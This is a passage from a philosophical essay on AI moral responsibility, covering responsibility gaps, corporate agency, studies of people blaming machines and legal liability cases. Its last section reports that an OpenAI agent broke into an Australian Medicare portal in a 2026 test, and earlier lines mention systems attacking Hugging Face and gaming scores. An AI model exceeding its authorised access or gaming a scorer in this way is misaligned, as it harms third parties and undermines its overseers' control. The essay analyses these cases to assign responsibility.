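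Floridi and Sanders' notion of accountability has a practical advantage, because a hospital can withdraw a program that keeps misreading scans without first deciding whether the program is to blame. But nobody needs the idea of accountability to explain why engineers repair or replace faulty valves. Calling a system accountable for harm, and not just a cause of it, adds only that the system passes Floridi and Sanders' test for agency, which even a spam filter can pass. Accountability in their sense is therefore much closer to causing harm than to being answerable for it. A harmful program can correctly be called accountable in this sense, but that doesn't show that a program could deserve blame, and Floridi and Sanders didn't intend it to.

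### The comparison with corporations

People often blame a company as well as the individuals who work for it, although a company has no feelings of its own. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that AI systems might likewise qualify as responsible under certain conditions. He and the philosopher Philip Pettit had already proposed that, to be held responsible, a group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge what is at stake, and control what it chooses. None of these conditions mentions feelings or a human body.

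List and Pettit think that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors are deciding whether to sell a heater, and their policy is to sell it if it is both safe and legal. Ruth thinks it is safe but illegal, Omar thinks it is legal but unsafe, and Clare thinks it is both safe and legal. If they vote on the two questions separately, "safe" and "legal" each win two to one, so the company sells the heater even though Ruth and Omar think it shouldn't. If the heater burns someone, both can say they were against selling it, and people may be tempted to blame the company.

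Bhargava and Velasquez argue that corporations are the wrong model for AI, whether or not corporations can be responsible. They grant for the sake of argument that a corporation has beliefs and intentions, but point out that it can act only through people. If those people are to blame, the corporation has an excuse, because it had no choice in what they made it do. Bhargava and Velasquez compare it to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he must commit a crime. If none of the people is to blame, it doesn't follow that the corporation is, because a bad outcome can be nobody's fault.

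Unlike a group, an AI system isn't made up of people and need not act through them. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a racist programmer who builds a system for approving mortgages and later gives up his racist beliefs. The system would go on making racist decisions, whereas a group would change if all its members gave up theirs. They conclude that anyone who thinks AI systems can be responsible should argue for it directly.

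The heater example weakens the comparison with the neuroscientist, because the company's decision went against what most of its directors wanted. But the directors still know what a burn feels like, so if moral understanding requires feeling, they can supply it to the company. A program has nobody inside it to do the same, so List's comparison can't answer Véliz. The comparison does show that people use "to blame" of things other than individual human beings, so using it of a program isn't a category mistake merely because a program isn't a human being.

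Bhargava and Velasquez also overstate the difference when they write that no human agents are involved in what an autonomous system does. A bank that uses the mortgage system can check the system's decisions and switch it off. If the bank keeps using it without checking, people at the bank contribute to each new refusal, even if the original programmer has reformed.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", and in 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Suppose that such a weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. The argument is roughly as follows:

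1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning machine does, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned.
3. The machine isn't to blame either. Sparrow's reason is that it can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.
4. So nobody is to blame for what the machine does.

Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for war crimes.

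A responsibility gap is supposed to be a case where nobody is to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes it from two problems where somebody is. If you step in chewing gum, somebody is to blame for dropping it, but you will probably never find out who. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. Several people had contributed, including a crewman who was asleep when he should have closed the doors, and it was hard to decide how much of the blame each deserved.

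The chapter rejects the first premise. Suppose a woman who knows she has epilepsy drives anyway, has a seizure, and injures a cyclist. She couldn't control the car during the seizure, but she is still responsible because she knew the risk, could weigh it against her reasons for driving, and decided to drive. Keshet is right that the movements of a seizure don't express a commitment, but her decision to drive did. Similarly, an officer who gives a child a gun is responsible if the child shoots civilians, although he doesn't control where the child aims. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can't predict each of its decisions, but he knows, or ought to know, that it may kill civilians.

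This answers much of the argument, but not all of it. If the driver had never had a seizure and had no reason to expect one, she would not be to blame. The chapter accepts that there may likewise be a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen what an AI system would do. How often such gaps arise depends on how specific the foresight has to be. Before July 2026, hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of systems would attack Hugging Face to find out about a scorer that didn't exist. But engineers have long known that a system may find an improper way to get a high score, like the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and picks it up again. If foreseeing that kind of behaviour is enough, the gap is small and shrinks with every incident companies learn about.

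A person's share of the blame can also shrink without disappearing. The chapter compares a soldier who uses a pistol to kill a terror suspect with one who tries to kill the suspect using a drone. Because of a manufacturing defect, the drone identifies the wrong man, and the soldier orders it to fire. The second soldier seems less responsible, since he relied on information from the drone. But the manufacturer may be responsible for the defect, so the total blame isn't necessarily smaller.

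The chapter adds that a gap might not matter very much. We hold people responsible partly to prevent further harm, which a programmer may be able to do by correcting the system, and partly to affirm the victim's worth, which a funeral can also do. The point about prevention is good, but the one about funerals is less convincing, because the family of someone killed by a machine will usually want an explanation and perhaps an apology as well. A company can provide both even if nobody in it is to blame, which is another reason to keep answerability separate from blame.

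### Whether people blame machines

Blaming the machine could fill a responsibility gap. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that treating AI as a moral agent is dangerous because it makes us forget that people with interests of their own built it. The more human the systems seem, the more easily their creators can avoid responsibility. Like Bryson's argument about railway companies, his argument concerns the effects of blaming a machine, not whether the machine could deserve it. Wasserziehr also describes AI systems as inanimate "for all that we know", which suggests that he treats their lack of an inner life as a question of fact.

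Blaming a system needn't reduce the blame its makers deserve. If a man hires someone to commit a murder, both can be fully to blame. But people may reason badly about this, so we should look at how they respond when machines cause harm.

In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Peter Kahn and colleagues had forty students each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which then misjudged their performance in a game and denied them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent attributed some moral accountability to Robovie. On average, they held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more accountable than a vending machine. The study was small and the wrong was minor, and a robot with a voice and a body may attract more blame than software does.

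Gabriel Lima and colleagues studied eight kinds of responsibility in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021). In two experiments with 200 participants each, people read about bail decisions in which either a person or an AI system took part, then rated how responsible the person or system was in each sense. They blamed the AI, and held it causally responsible, about as much as a person doing the same task. But they assigned people more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present and future duties. They also expected both people and AI systems to justify their decisions.

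In *Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima and colleagues reported two further studies with 3,559 participants in total. Participants wanted to punish automated systems that caused harm, although they didn't attribute mental states to the systems. They also didn't think punishment would deter the systems or give them what they deserved, and they were unwilling to let the systems own assets, which a system would need to pay a fine.

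These judgements are hard to combine into a consistent view. Participants may have used "blame" to mean a mixture of causing harm and making people angry, or may have rated the machine's blame only because a questionnaire asked them to. They found the questions meaningful, but the questions could still be confused, since the visitor to Oxford also thought his question made sense. The results also don't show that blaming a machine protects its makers. In Epstein and colleagues' study of AI-generated art, describing the system as an artist increased the responsibility people assigned to the technologist who built it.

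### Who has to pay

Courts and legislatures usually don't have to decide whether a machine deserves blame, because they can make a person or company liable for what the machine does. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. The reply linked to a page on the same website, which said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied in time, but the airline refused the reduction.

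In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this argument remarkable and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a phrase later accounts often misattribute to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and he ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

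Rivers treated the chatbot as something like a page of text. He would probably still have ruled against Air Canada if he had treated it as an employee, since companies are normally liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work. He therefore didn't need to decide whether the chatbot was an agent or whether it understood the question.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence in a civil case, that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so a court can accept that a system acted autonomously and still hold the defendant liable. The law doesn't depend on the idea that computers can't be accountable, although Baker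 Botts interprets it as a consequence of that idea.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill written before it passed, found no case in which the autonomy defence had succeeded. It cited *Moffatt* as one attempt to use it. Two business groups, Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that the bill would also stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text still lets defendants dispute whether they caused the harm, argue that it wasn't foreseeable, or show that somebody else was at fault.

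The law doesn't completely close the responsibility gap. If a company took every reasonable precaution and its system did something nobody could have foreseen, the victim might get no compensation. Legislatures can go further by imposing strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness. In many places, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, even if she locked the cage carefully. The tiger is an agent if any animal is, but a court can hold its keeper liable without deciding whether it meant to hurt anyone.

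### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned a tool-using system to research public spending on medicine in Australia in an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the system first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the system had accessed patients' records. The company had documented the breach internally by 12 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

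In its first public statement, OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend", according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The company attributed the actions to its models and denied intending them, but it did not claim that the models were to blame. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he admitted the company's response to the breach "was not good enough". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as also saying that the breach itself "should not have happened".

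At the hearing, members of the inquiry asked Kwon why OpenAI had waited so long. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his reply that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to notify people even with partial information. Kwon could answer for the delay because he could explain the company's reasons, accept that they were inadequate and commit it to acting differently. A record of the system's reasoning might help to explain why it broke into the portal, but the system had no part in the decision to delay and no power to change OpenAI's procedures.

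ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the government also set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. Questions about the system's mind are harder to avoid in a criminal case than in a claim for compensation, because hacking offences usually require that someone intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI had that intention or knowledge, and a court can't try the system, there may be no offender, even though a person who did the same thing deliberately could go to prison. Finding that the system intended to break in would not by itself solve this problem, since it would not show that anybody at the company intended it. Parliament could instead make it an offence to run such a system without adequate safeguards, and a prosecutor would then need to prove only what the company did and knew.
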